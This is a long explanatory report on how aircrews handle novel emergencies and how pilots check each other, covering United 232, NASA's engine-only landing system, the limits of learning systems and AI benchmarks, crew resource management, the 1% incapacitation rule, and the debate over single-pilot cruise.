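where V is the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. The DC-10 had settled at about 210 knots, or 108 metres per second, which gives a period of about 49 seconds. To damp the oscillation, the crew had to adjust the thrust well before the nose reached the top or bottom of its swing, using engines that respond slowly. A pilot who waits until the altitude looks wrong is already too late.

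The crew learned to do this roughly, with help from a DC-10 instructor who was travelling as a passenger and took over the throttles. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but couldn't control the aircraft precisely enough for a normal landing. The aircraft broke up on the runway, and more than 180 of the 296 people on board survived.

The best evidence of the crew's skill comes from simulator tests described in the NTSB's 1990 report on the accident. Other experienced DC-10 pilots tried to land with the same damage. They could control the speed, direction, touchdown point or rate of descent separately, but hardly ever all at once. The board concluded that airlines couldn't realistically train crews to make such a landing.

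Survival alone is a poor measure of how well a crew flew. In 1985, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 lost all its hydraulics and most of its tail fin. Its crew used the throttles to keep it in the air for more than 30 minutes before it hit a mountain, killing more than 500 people. The missing fin may have made that aircraft much harder to control, so the different outcomes don't show which crew flew better.

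### What the crews contributed

The table lists five things these crews did that were not on any checklist. The last column is a guess at what an automatic system would need in order to do the same.

| Contribution | Example | What automation would need |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between goals | The US Airways captain put a survivable landing ahead of reaching a runway | A ranking of goals that someone has set in advance, or a way to work one out |
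| Combining unusual cues | The Qantas crew had fuel alerts, a tail camera and a colleague's view of the wing | Cameras, and software that can interpret damage |
| Setting an instruction aside | The Qantas crew stopped transferring fuel | A way to detect that a listed step no longer suits the aircraft |
| Inventing a test | The Qantas captain checked the handling in each configuration | Safe limits for the test, and a standard for passing it |
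| Accepting a loss | The US Airways captain gave up the aircraft to save the people | Permission to choose a landing that destroys the aircraft |

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Garmin's Autoland selects only airports, so it would never choose a river. Engineers could add rivers and fields to its options, but they would have to decide when a river is better than a distant runway.

Pilots don't reliably make these contributions either. The Hapag-Lloyd crew kept to their original goal until the fuel ran out, and the Voepass crew disregarded alerts they should have acted on. People remember flights like US Airways 1549 because they ended well, so these flights show what crews can do in a novel situation but not how often they succeed.

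### Turning improvisation into software

NASA later automated the throttle control that had been so hard for the United crew. Its researchers had found that pilots of many types of aircraft could keep rough control with the throttles but found it extremely hard to land safely on a runway, so they wrote software that controls the engines directly. The pilot selects a descent angle and a direction with the ordinary autopilot knobs, and the computer adjusts the thrust using the same kind of feedback as an autopilot. On the MD-11, a successor to the DC-10, this required only software changes to its existing computers.

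On 29 August 1995, test pilot Gordon Fullerton landed an MD-11 in California using engine power alone, which NASA describes as a first for a transport aircraft. The test programme lasted 25 hours and included three landings without the normal flight controls. In smooth air, the system kept the flight path within half a degree of the pilot's command. All sixteen visiting pilots who tried the system flew a successful approach on their first attempt when it followed the runway's radio beams.

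The researchers also tested whether a crew needed training. Two pilots who had never seen the system flew a simulator, and the researchers turned off all the hydraulics just after take-off. The pilots learned from a notice that the system was available and how to engage it. They practised with it, planned a return to Los Angeles and followed the radio beams down to 20 feet. At that height the aircraft floated along the runway, because the software for the last part of the landing didn't suit their flap setting, and they had to go around.

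This is strong evidence that software can take over a task that once required an exceptional crew, but weaker evidence that the system would have saved flight 232. The MD-11 was undamaged, and the researchers tested it with the hydraulics off only at altitude, not during a landing. Steering was sluggish, and in turbulence a new pilot needed three or four attempts to line up well with the runway without the radio beams. The flight tests also relied on a working engine under each wing.

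The system didn't become standard equipment on airliners. Interest in it revived after a missile hit a DHL Airbus A300 cargo aircraft near Baghdad in November 2003, according to Defense Daily's *system enables safe landings with total failure of normal flight controls*. That crew also lost all their hydraulics but landed at Baghdad by working the throttles by hand.

Engineers had also found a simpler solution, which was to fit the MD-11 with valves that close if hydraulic fluid drains through a damaged tail. The valves preserve enough pressure to move some of the control surfaces, which should allow a safe landing. This makes a crew much less likely to need to control the plane with engine thrust alone.

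Accidents can lead to new procedures. In 1974, the crew of a B-52 bomber lost hydraulic control of the tail and improvised with the throttles and airbrakes. The nose broke off on landing, but all eight people aboard survived. The US Air Force then made test flights and wrote a procedure. Burcham and colleagues report that another crew followed it after a similar failure in 1981 and landed hard enough to crack the fuselage, but nobody was hurt.

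The claim that only a person could have done something is therefore often true for just a few years. But NASA's engineers knew which failure they were solving because several crews had already faced it. The case for leaving the decision to people is stronger the first time something happens, unless a machine can also work out what to do without a prepared solution.

### Why learning systems fail outside their training data

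A pattern that fits the training examples well can be badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose engineers train a learning system to predict how far an aircraft will roll after landing. If the brakes slow it at a steady 2 metres per second squared, the true distance is

distance = V² ÷ (2 × 2)

with the speed V in metres per second. All the training examples are ordinary landings between 120 and 150 knots. Over that range the true curve is almost straight, so the system learns a straight line:

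distance = 953 + 17.9 × (speed in knots − 120)

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common.

| Landing | True distance (m) | Prediction (m) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 knots | 953 | 953 | None |
| 135 knots | 1,206 | 1,221 | 15 m too long |
| 150 knots | 1,489 | 1,489 | None |
| 200 knots, flaps failed | 2,647 | 2,382 | 265 m too short |
| 140 knots, brakes half as effective | 2,594 | 1,310 | 1,284 m too short |

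The system does very well in any test that uses ordinary landings. At 200 knots its prediction is wrong by 265 metres, but a simple check could catch this because the speed is outside the range of the training data. The last case is more dangerous because the speed is normal and the system has no input for the state of the brakes, so nothing warns anyone that the prediction is wrong by half.

Engineers could add the state of the brakes as an input, but then they would need examples of landings with damaged brakes. Most of those would have to come from a simulator, which includes only the kinds of damage somebody has thought of. A physics formula written by hand would handle the higher speed correctly but would still need the state of the brakes as an input. Conventional programs have limits too, as the Qantas crew's trouble with their landing software showed.

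People also do worse outside their training, as the airline pilots in Gawron's study did when ice stalled the aircraft. So the relevant comparison is between a machine and real pilots in the same unfamiliar situation.

### Does AI still handle novelty poorly?

The stopping-distance system does one narrow job. Large language models are much more general, and some of them have recently become far better at unfamiliar tasks. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small environments, similar to video games, that come without instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of these environments.

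The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, as revised in April 2026, reports that the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5% at the benchmark's release. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup. The claim that AI handles novelty poorly fairly described results on this benchmark in March but was out of date by September.

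The score also depended on the software around the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models. The gap suggests that a regulator would have to test the whole installation on an aircraft, because a model's score with one set of supporting software may be a poor guide to its performance with another.

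A high score on ARC-AGI-3 leaves several things unknown about flight:

- **Time.** The US Airways crew had seconds to choose a direction. A good answer that arrives a minute later could be useless.
- **Exploration.** A player can learn the rules of a game by trying things. On an aircraft, a bad experiment may be impossible to reverse, and the Qantas captain tested the handling in small steps for that reason.
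- **False data.** The display in a game is accurate, but an aircraft's sensors may not be.
- **Competing goals.** Each game has a goal to discover. A crew may have to decide how much risk to people on the ground is acceptable for a better chance of saving the passengers.
- **Rare failures.** Even a perfect score on a benchmark can't prove the very low failure rate that regulators require of a critical system.

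Research closer to the flight deck has mostly looked at helping pilots. Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *LeRAAT*, connected a language model to a flight simulator and gave it live flight data, weather and the aircraft's manuals so it could advise a pilot during an emergency. This shows that the parts can work together, but not that crews make better decisions with the advice.

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how 32 professional pilots chose where to divert. They compared a tool that recommended airports with one that gave pilots relevant information throughout the flight. Pilots decided faster when they had both, and the continuous information helped them think beyond what the system covered. This matters in a novel situation, where the system may lack the most important fact.

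In 2024, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced that software trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, had flown a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a piloted one. Safety pilots were on board but didn't have to take over during the dogfights. The flights tested the software's ability to adapt, because an opponent's moves are hard to predict. But the aircraft was undamaged and the software had practised the task many times in simulation, so the test wasn't much like flying an A380 with a hole in its wing.

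A fair test of how AI handles airline emergencies would need scenarios that were not in its training data. Language models have probably been trained on many descriptions of US Airways 1549, so a model that recommends landing in the Hudson may only be repeating them. Researchers could invent failures and test both the AI and ordinary airline crews on them in a simulator, with the same instruments and the same amount of time. The tests should include some false readings and some cases in which the usual procedure is the right answer, because improvising when the checklist applies is also dangerous.

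## How two pilots check each other

The crews of Qantas 32 and United 232 had extra pilots to help them. An airliner normally has two pilots, partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Airlines have a formal procedure for this, called the cross-check, in which one pilot independently checks the other's action, entry or decision.

### The procedure

At set points, the pilot flying or the pilot monitoring makes a callout, such as "one thousand to go" before the aircraft levels off. The monitoring pilot also compares each important entry with the clearance. This is a much stronger check than asking the other pilot whether the entry is right, because a pilot who has made a mistake usually thinks the entry is correct.

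A pilot who sees a discrepancy is supposed to challenge it by stating the facts ("we're 15 knots slow") and then saying what to do ("add power"). If the other pilot doesn't respond, the monitoring pilot may have to say "I have control" and take over. Under the "two communication" rule in *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of ICAO's medical manual, a pilot should suspect that a colleague is unwell after two remarks without an appropriate response, or after one if the aircraft has strayed significantly from the normal procedure or flight path.

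The design of the controls can make it harder for one pilot to take over from the other. On most Boeing airliners, the two control columns move together, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing. The sidesticks on most Airbus airliners move separately, and a pilot takes priority by pressing a button. According to the BEA, the monitoring pilot on Air France 447 took priority during the stall without announcing it, and the pilot flying took it back almost immediately, also without announcing it.

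### Catching a wrong altitude

Suppose a controller clears an airliner to descend from 35,000 feet to 31,000, while another aircraft is crossing below at 30,000. The pilot flying dials in 30,000 by mistake. The crew have several chances to catch this:

| Stage | What should happen | Would it catch this error? |
|---|---|---|
| Readback | The pilot monitoring repeats "31,000" to the controller | No. This catches a misheard clearance, but the crew heard this one correctly |
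| Setting | The pilot flying reads the selected altitude aloud from the display | Possibly, but a pilot may say the number they meant to set |
| Confirmation | The pilot monitoring compares the display with the clearance | Yes, if they look at the number and remember the clearance |
| Mode | One pilot reads the autopilot's mode aloud | Probably not, because the mode is correct and only the target is wrong |
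| Altitude callout | The pilot monitoring calls "one thousand to go" | Yes, if they expect to level off at 31,000 |

The altitude callout can fail if the monitoring pilot relies on the display. If the aircraft is cleared to descend to 31,000 feet but the display shows a target of 30,000, a pilot who remembers the clearance will expect to make the call at 32,000 feet and will notice the error. A pilot who only adds 1,000 feet to the displayed target will make the call at 31,000, just as the aircraft descends through its cleared altitude.

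At 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft takes 2 minutes and 40 seconds to reach 31,000 feet. If the monitoring pilot notices the error during that time, they can challenge it by saying, "We were cleared to 31,000, and you've set 30,000." The pilot flying can then correct the setting or, if the pilots disagree, they can ask the controller. If the pilot flying doesn't react and the aircraft is about to pass 31,000 feet, the monitoring pilot should take control and level off.

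In some airspace, the aircraft transmits its selected altitude to air traffic control, so a controller may also notice the error before the aircraft reaches the wrong altitude. If everyone misses it and the aircraft gets too close to another, the collision avoidance system (TCAS) should still command both crews to move apart.

### How many errors crews catch

Crews often skip parts of this procedure. In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), NASA psychologist Key Dismukes and airline captain Ben Berman reported 899 deviations from procedure on 60 airline flights, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 391 involved monitoring, 194 checklists and 314 other procedures. The crews caught only about 18% of the deviations.

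The result is good evidence that crews often don't carry out cross-checks as written, but it doesn't mean that they miss 82% of dangerous errors. Many of the deviations were small, such as a late callout, and a pilot may see no reason to correct one that has already passed. Pilots are probably more careful when an observer is sitting behind them, so an ordinary flight may have more deviations.

In a 2004 study, Matthew Thomas and colleagues observed normal airline flights and found that crews detected fewer than half of their errors. In Casner and Schooler's simulator study, the monitoring pilots missed a quarter of their altitude callouts. These figures measure different things, but both suggest that a second pilot catches far fewer mistakes than one would if crews followed the written procedure perfectly.

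### United Airlines flight 173

Even when a pilot notices a problem, the crew may not act on it. On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 carrying 189 people was approaching Portland, Oregon. When the crew lowered the landing gear, they heard a thump and one of the gear lights didn't come on. Mechanical markers on the wings indicated that the wheels were down, but the captain decided to circle while the crew worked on the problem and the flight attendants prepared the cabin.

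They circled for about an hour. The first officer asked about the fuel several times. About 25 minutes before the crash, the captain said to allow for another 15 minutes, and the flight engineer replied that this would leave them really low on fuel. The captain kept preparing for the landing, and neither of the others told him plainly that they had to land immediately. The engines ran out of fuel, and the aircraft crashed about six miles from the airport, killing ten people.

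The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond to the crew's warnings. It also said the other two crew members had either not fully understood how serious the situation was or not managed to make it clear to him. All three had the fuel gauges in front of them, so another gauge would probably have made little difference.

In its 1979 report, the NTSB recommended teaching captains to involve their crews in decisions and teaching the other crew members to be more assertive. NASA held a workshop on the subject the same year, and United started a training programme in 1981. Flight 173 and other accidents that revealed similar problems led to these changes. The training became known as cockpit resource management, and later as crew resource management (CRM). It covers briefings, dividing up work, asking questions and speaking up, and crews practise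 these skills together in simulators. Since the late 1990s, the FAA has required US airlines to provide it.

CRM later expanded to include flight attendants. *Flight Crew Incapacitation* describes a 1989 accident in Britain in which the pilots of a Boeing 737 shut down the wrong engine. Cabin crew had seen flames coming from the other engine, but the pilots never received that information. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth, killing 47 people.

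### Does the training work?

In *Team Training in the Skies* (2001), Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management (CRM) training. Participants generally liked the training, learned from it and often worked together better afterwards, though this teamwork was mostly observed in simulators. Salas and colleagues couldn't determine whether the training made airlines safer. In 2008, Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined the results of 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge, but too little evidence to judge the effect on accidents.

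Accident records give some indirect evidence that CRM works. Susan Baker and colleagues studied 558 US airline mishaps from 1983 to 2002 and found that the rate of mishaps involving poor crew interaction fell by 68%, from 2.8 to 0.9 per 10 million flights. But mishaps involving several other kinds of pilot error also fell sharply over the same period, as equipment and procedures improved, so CRM may not explain the whole decline.

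A controlled trial of accident rates is practically impossible now that almost every airline provides CRM training. Individual pilots are also hard to assess because, according to *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, they are suspicious of anything that seems to measure their personality. The best-supported conclusion is that CRM improves how crews communicate. That probably prevents some accidents, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

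### Why the pilots' errors aren't independent

If two pilots made their mistakes independently, cross-checking would be extremely effective. Suppose a pilot sets the wrong altitude once in every 1,000 clearances, and two later checks each miss one error in ten. The chance that the error gets past both checks is

1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000

Now suppose that in 5% of these errors, both pilots misheard the clearance in the same way. Neither check can catch those, because the wrong number looks right to both pilots. The chance becomes

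1/1,000 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/100) ≈ 1 in 17,000

A third check of the same kind would reduce the chance of an error getting through only to about 1 in 20,000. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the readback is valuable. The controller who hears it knows the correct altitude even if both pilots misheard.

Two pilots can make the same mistake because they share much of their information. They hear the same radio calls, and their displays may use the same sensors. One pilot can also persuade the other of a mistaken explanation. At Kegworth, the pilots agreed on which engine to shut down, but it was the wrong one.

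**Rank** affects who speaks up. A 1994 NTSB study examined 37 major US airline accidents in which crew errors played a part. In 31 of them, someone had failed to monitor or challenge an error. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. One likely explanation is that first officers find it harder to challenge a captain than the other way round. Captains may also take the more difficult flights, which would account for some of the difference.

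**Fatigue and distraction** can affect both pilots at once. They often start work at the same hour and may both be short of sleep. On 25 January 2024, both pilots of a Batik Air A320 in Indonesia were asleep at the same time for about 28 minutes. The captain was taking an agreed nap, and the first officer dozed off while he was supposed to be flying. On Northwest 188, both pilots were absorbed in a conversation about schedules.

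An airline can make the checks somewhat more independent. For example, the monitoring pilot can calculate the take-off speed separately before the two pilots compare answers, and the captain can ask for the first officer's opinion before giving their own. The second pilot can still be tired or mistaken, but is less likely to copy the first pilot's error.

### The 1% rule

The other main reason for a second pilot is that the first may become incapacitated. Many aviation doctors use the "1% rule", which allows a pilot to fly with a second pilot if the risk of medical incapacitation is no more than 1% a year.

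Evans (2009), in *Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots*, explains that the rule sets a target of no more than one fatal accident from all causes in 10 million flying hours. One system, such as the pilots, should account for no more than a tenth of these accidents, and medical problems should account for no more than a tenth of the pilots' share. The limit for medical problems is therefore one fatal accident in a billion flying hours.

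There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a yearly risk of 1% is

0.01 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1.14 in a million per hour

The rule assumes that only 10% of flight time is critical, and that the second pilot fails to recover from 1 in 100 incapacitations during that time. The risk of a fatal accident is therefore

1.14 in a million × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 1.14 in a billion per hour

This applies to one pilot. If both have a 1% yearly risk, the chance that one of them becomes incapacitated is about twice as high, so the result is about 2.3 in a billion. The rule is approximate, and this difference matters less than whether the rule's assumptions are right.

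The 1% yearly risk of incapacitation is a limit, and the average pilot's risk is well below it. Evans and Radcliffe (2012), in *The Annual Incapacitation Rate of Commercial Pilots*, estimated a minimum rate of 0.25% a year for British commercial pilots, on duty or off. However, official records miss some cases. *Flight Crew Incapacitation* cites two anonymous surveys in which about 30% of airline pilots said they had been incapacitated at some point while flying. Stomach and bowel trouble was the most common cause, and only about 4% thought the incapacitation had directly threatened safety.

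The **critical time of 10%** comes from a one-hour flight on which the first and last three minutes are critical. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023), in *Refreshing the "1% Rule" as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level*, checked the rule for the FAA against newer data. They used a typical two-hour flight, with 3% of it spent in the critical period below 1,500 feet. Even with a slightly higher hourly incapacitation rate of 1.17 in a million, this reduces the estimated risk to about 0.35 in a billion.

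The figure of one failed recovery in 100 is based on a simulator study that P. J. Chapman, the medical director of a British airline, published in 1984. In about 800 tests, one pilot pretended to become subtly incapacitated at a critical moment, with no other major failure. The simulated aircraft crashed in 1 of every 400 tests. The rule's designers raised the failure rate to 1 in 100 because crews in a simulator may expect something to happen.

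A rate of 1 in 400 means only about two crashes in the whole study, so that adjustment may be less cautious than it sounds. Two crashes are reasonably compatible with any true rate between about 0.03% and 0.9%. An earlier study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen, reported in 1971, was much more worrying. When captains in a simulator feigned a subtle incapacitation on approach, the aircraft hit the ground about 25% of the time because the first officer didn't take over.

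Airlines introduced incapacitation training in the 1970s, which may explain much of the difference between the studies. If the failure rate were still 25%, the risk would be about 28 in a billion, far above the target. The rule therefore depends on crews receiving the training and remembering it.

Too few cases have been recorded on real flights to settle the number. *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004) identified 47 US airline flights between 1993 and 1998 on which a pilot was incapacitated or impaired. Two had accidents, neither of them fatal. Adding the FAA's 51 cases from the 1980s gives 98 cases without a fatal accident. Under the rule, one in 1,000 incapacitations would lead to a fatal accident, counting all phases of flight. The 98 cases are consistent with that rate, but also with one as high as about 3%.

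The rule assumes that a pilot's incapacitation poses no risk outside the critical time. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas list this among the rule's weakest assumptions, because the remaining pilot still has to finish the flight alone. If 1 in 1,000 incapacitations outside the critical time led to a fatal accident, that would add about 1.1 in a billion to their risk estimate of 0.35 in a billion. A chance that seems negligible for one flight can add more risk than the entire critical period, because the aircraft spends much more time in cruise.

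The rule also works poorly for mental illness. Evans notes that many conditions, especially psychiatric ones, aren't suited to numerical analysis. According to *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, training seems less effective at preventing accidents from mental than from physical incapacitation.

### When one pilot is alone

The 1% rule assumes that the second pilot can reach the controls. On 17 February 2024, the captain of a Lufthansa A321 flying from Frankfurt to Seville left the flight deck to use the toilet. Thirty-six seconds later, the voice recorder began to pick up sounds of the first officer becoming severely incapacitated. He had a seizure caused by an undetected neurological condition. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, describes the Spanish investigation in *A321, en-route, northeast of Madrid Spain, 2024*.

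During the seizure, he switched off one of the flight-control computers and pressed the right rudder pedal with a force of 50 kilograms. The autopilot stayed on, corrected the resulting roll of 5 degrees and continued to follow the route. A harder push on the pedal would have disconnected the autopilot.

The captain came back after eight minutes and entered the normal door code five times, and a flight attendant called on the intercom, but neither got an answer. The captain then entered the emergency code, which unlocks the door after a delay unless someone inside blocks it. Before the delay ended, the first officer managed to open the door himself. The captain took control and diverted to Madrid, where the aircraft landed about 20 minutes later.

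AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Madrid on Feb 17th 2024, first officer incapacitated* (2025) reports that investigators found the aircraft, with 205 people on board, flew for about ten minutes without either pilot supervising it. The autopilot handled this well because nothing else went wrong, but nobody could have responded to a loss of cabin pressure or a collision warning during that time.

The Spanish investigators also found 287 cases of pilot incapacitation in European records from 2019 to 2024. In three of them, a pilot involuntarily moved the controls, and in two of those the autopilot disconnected. Both pilots were on the flight deck each time, so the other pilot could take over immediately. On the Lufthansa flight, the captain was locked outside the flight deck and could not have taken over immediately if the autopilot had disconnected.

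On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, an A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, deliberately crashed the aircraft. When the captain left the flight deck, the co-pilot kept the door locked so he could not return, and set the autopilot to descend into the Alps. All 150 people on board died. The BEA found that the co-pilot had a serious mental illness, which he had hidden from his employer.

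A monitoring pilot would normally have challenged the altitude setting at once, but the captain was outside the cockpit. The door lock could override his emergency code because its designers wanted to keep out hijackers who had forced someone to reveal the code.

Crashes caused by pilot suicide are extremely rare. In *On doctors' accountability and flight deck safety*, Vuorio, Laukkala and colleagues (2015) estimated that suicide accounts for about 0.3% of fatal accidents in general aviation, and thought the share was probably lower in commercial air transport. Medical checks can't be relied on to find a condition that a pilot conceals, and *Flight Crew Incapacitation* warns that pilots may hide more if the standards seem unjust.

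After the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that airlines always keep two authorised people on the flight deck, so a flight attendant would come in when a pilot left. In 2016, it began letting airlines decide after assessing the risks. Lufthansa dropped its requirement because it thought the second person did not improve safety. The Spanish investigators disagreed after the A321 incident, pointing out that a flight attendant could have raised the alarm and opened the door. They asked EASA to have airlines reassess the risk.

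A flight attendant would clearly have helped on the Lufthansa flight. It is less certain that one could have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot, because flight attendants aren't trained to fly and might not recognise a dangerous setting in time. Neither case shows how risky planned single-pilot cruise would be, which a large European study examined separately.

### The Cessna Citation exemptions

In principle, regulators could measure the value of a second pilot by comparing flights with one pilot and flights with two. A recent American decision on small jets does not provide that comparison. Some older Cessna Citation business jets require two pilots, but since 1984 the FAA had issued exemptions that let specially trained pilots fly them alone. It ended this policy in late September 2026.

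FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives two main reasons for ending the exemptions. The first is that many training providers had broken the conditions of their exemptions. A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training in the wrong kind of simulator and improper pilot checks, some with falsified records. Of the 14 exemption holders in one category, 13 lost their exemption or couldn't extend it.

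The second reason is the accident record. Over 18 years, the older Citations flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate of other Citation models certified for one pilot and flown that way. This suggests that the older jets were riskier to fly alone than the newer ones, perhaps because of their design, their age or their pilots' training. The comparison doesn't measure the benefit of a second pilot, because both groups flew with only one.

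The FAA also calculated the accident rate per aircraft instead of per flight hour. Suppose 1,000 older jets each fly 200 hours a year and have four accidents, while 1,000 newer jets each fly 100 hours and have two. The older jets have twice as many accidents per aircraft, but both groups have 20 per million hours. If the older jets instead fly fewer hours than the newer ones, their risk per hour is more than twice as high. Nobody outside the FAA can tell how the risks compare without knowing the hours flown.

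The notice also cites two fatal accidents. One, in May 2025, killed six people on board a Citation near San Diego. Its pilot had received an improper check six months earlier. AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* reports that the other killed all seven people on board at Statesville, North Carolina, in December 2025. A qualified pilot was flying with his son, who had a private pilot's licence but wasn't qualified as second-in-command. The NTSB hadn't determined the probable cause of either accident.

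The FAA's case is stronger on training than on accident rates. An exemption is supposed to provide an equivalent level of safety, which the agency can hardly claim if the required training didn't take place. But missed training doesn't show that a properly trained pilot is unsafe alone. On 29 September, two industry groups asked for a delay of at least 90 days for operators who had followed the rules. According to AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*, they complained that the FAA hadn't released the accident data.

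In October, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told an industry conference that he was willing to keep discussing the decision. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that he said the single-pilot Citations had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot operations. This comparison differs from the one in the notice, and it would be much more relevant to the value of a second pilot if the FAA published the figures behind it.

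Bedford also showed interest in a proposal to combine extra training with an approved modification to the aircraft. AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* reports that the FAA had not announced a policy change or a timetable for restoring single-pilot flights.

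## Judging a proposal to leave one pilot alone in cruise

Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would keep both airline pilots on duty for take-off and landing but leave one alone at the controls in cruise while the other slept. Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would put only one pilot on the aircraft, who would have no second pilot to wake for help. EASA commissioned a study of both ideas, led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. In June 2025 the researchers concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that eMCO is as safe as flying with two pilots on duty.

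### How a rest segment would work

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, describe a procedure based on information from manufacturers and on the study's own simulator experiments:

1. **Check the conditions.** The autopilot is on, the aircraft has no fault that would cut the segment short, and the crew expect no weather or airspace problem that would.
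2. **Brief.** The pilots review the state of the aircraft, the route ahead, what to do if something fails, and what they expect at the end of the segment. The experiments suggested adding diversion airports and their weather.
3. **Rest.** One pilot leaves the controls. The other flies, navigates and handles the radio, with the seat belt fastened throughout.
4. **End the segment early if necessary.** The lone pilot wakes the other after an engine failure, an unexpected change of speed, altitude or heading, or a security threat that involves the pilots. A workload or decision that is too much for one person is also a trigger.
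5. **Recover.** In the experiments, the pilot who had been resting was not allowed to act or join in decisions for 15 minutes.
6. **Brief again.** The lone pilot reports what has happened, and the two divide up the work.

In the experiments, all of this took 150 minutes, including waking, recovery and the return briefing, so the resting pilot had about two hours to sleep.

Airlines in Europe already use controlled rest. European guidance limits each nap to 45 minutes and adds 20 minutes of recovery, so the other pilot can be effectively alone for just over an hour. Hilditch (2020) found that pilots at one airline used controlled rest on 55% of night flights and 34% of day flights. Supporters of eMCO can fairly say that some airliners already spend part of the cruise with one pilot awake. But controlled rest is meant for unexpected tiredness, while under eMCO airlines would plan flights around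 long periods with one pilot on duty.

### The arguments and the interests behind them

Very long flights now carry three or four pilots so that two can fly while the others rest. eMCO is meant to reduce that number. On a flight with 11 hours of cruise, three pilots taking turns can each have about 3 hours 40 minutes off duty, with two always at the controls. With two pilots and four eMCO segments, each pilot would have 5 hours away from the controls, but only one pilot would be at the controls for 10 of the 11 hours.

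Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough that, with extra systems and training, one pilot could manage long stretches of cruise. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on such a scheme for the A350. Airlines would spend less on crew, and a manufacturer could sell an aircraft that needs fewer pilots.

Any savings for airlines would depend on the limits on pilots' working hours. Rutten and colleagues assumed these limits would not change, so they expected no economic benefit. To save money, an airline would need permission for two pilots to work a flight that now requires three or four. The case for eMCO therefore depends heavily on how tired those two pilots would be.

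Pilot unions say a second pilot must be at the controls to catch mistakes and take over at once. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, called its campaign against the idea "One Means None", because if the only pilot on duty collapses, no pilot is left at the controls. Unions also see eMCO as a step towards SiPO. They have an interest in protecting their members' jobs, though their members would also be on board if something went wrong.

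*Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting* (Ferraiuolo, 2024) records a more specific objection from Juan Carlos Lozano of IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. He pointed out that the proposal would not change licensing requirements, so the pilot left alone could be a first officer with the minimum experience. He asked the researchers to test that case, and they said they would try.

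The researchers consulted a group that included representatives of manufacturers, airlines and pilots. According to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025), the subject was so sensitive that the project stayed off social media and out of public conferences. The researchers could not judge how well the manufacturers' planned systems would work because the manufacturers did not give them the details.

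### What happened in the simulators

The researchers ran two sets of simulator experiments. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, by Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, describes the set that studied sleep, fatigue and boredom in an A320 simulator. Ten pilots took part, in five crews. According to the workshop minutes, the plan was to start at midnight and put the pilots in the simulator at about five or six in the morning, so that they would be tired enough to sleep.

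Four of the five crews reported high fatigue during the eMCO segment, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep while they were supposed to be flying. This is a serious warning about night flights, when an airline would most want its pilots to rest. But the timing was designed to make them tired, and the result doesn't separate the effect of being alone from the effect of being awake at dawn. Rutten and colleagues found no good evidence elsewhere on how spending long periods alone in a cockpit affects fatigue.

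The lone pilots rated their workload at or below a comfortable, busy pace and reported being bored throughout. Giving them more to do might keep them awake, but the monitoring pilots in Casner and Schooler's study missed more callouts when they were busy.

The researchers also tested how crews dealt with an engine fire, and found no difference in performance between flights with an interrupted eMCO segment and flights without one. This result is weaker than it sounds. The fire was not the reason for ending the segment, so the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when it started, though for less than three minutes. The lone pilot never had to face the fire alone. The sample was also too small to rule out a large effect. If eMCO caused one crew in five to mishandle a fire, the chance of seeing no such failure among five crews would be

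0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Crews said they found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted segment. They had no set procedure for the return briefing, so a better briefing might help.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the other experiment, which tested normal flight and system failures in an A350 simulator. The researchers planned for about ten crews per task, in sessions of about an hour. With a complex failure, the lone pilot's workload could be high, although it varied a lot between crews. The pilots could complete all the recovery actions alone only if they still had an autopilot.

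In one scenario, a passenger became ill. Pilots who expected the extra work and woke their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited. One lone pilot chose the wrong diversion airport. The two pilots noticed the mistake only after the other returned and they worked through the problem with the FOR-DEC method.

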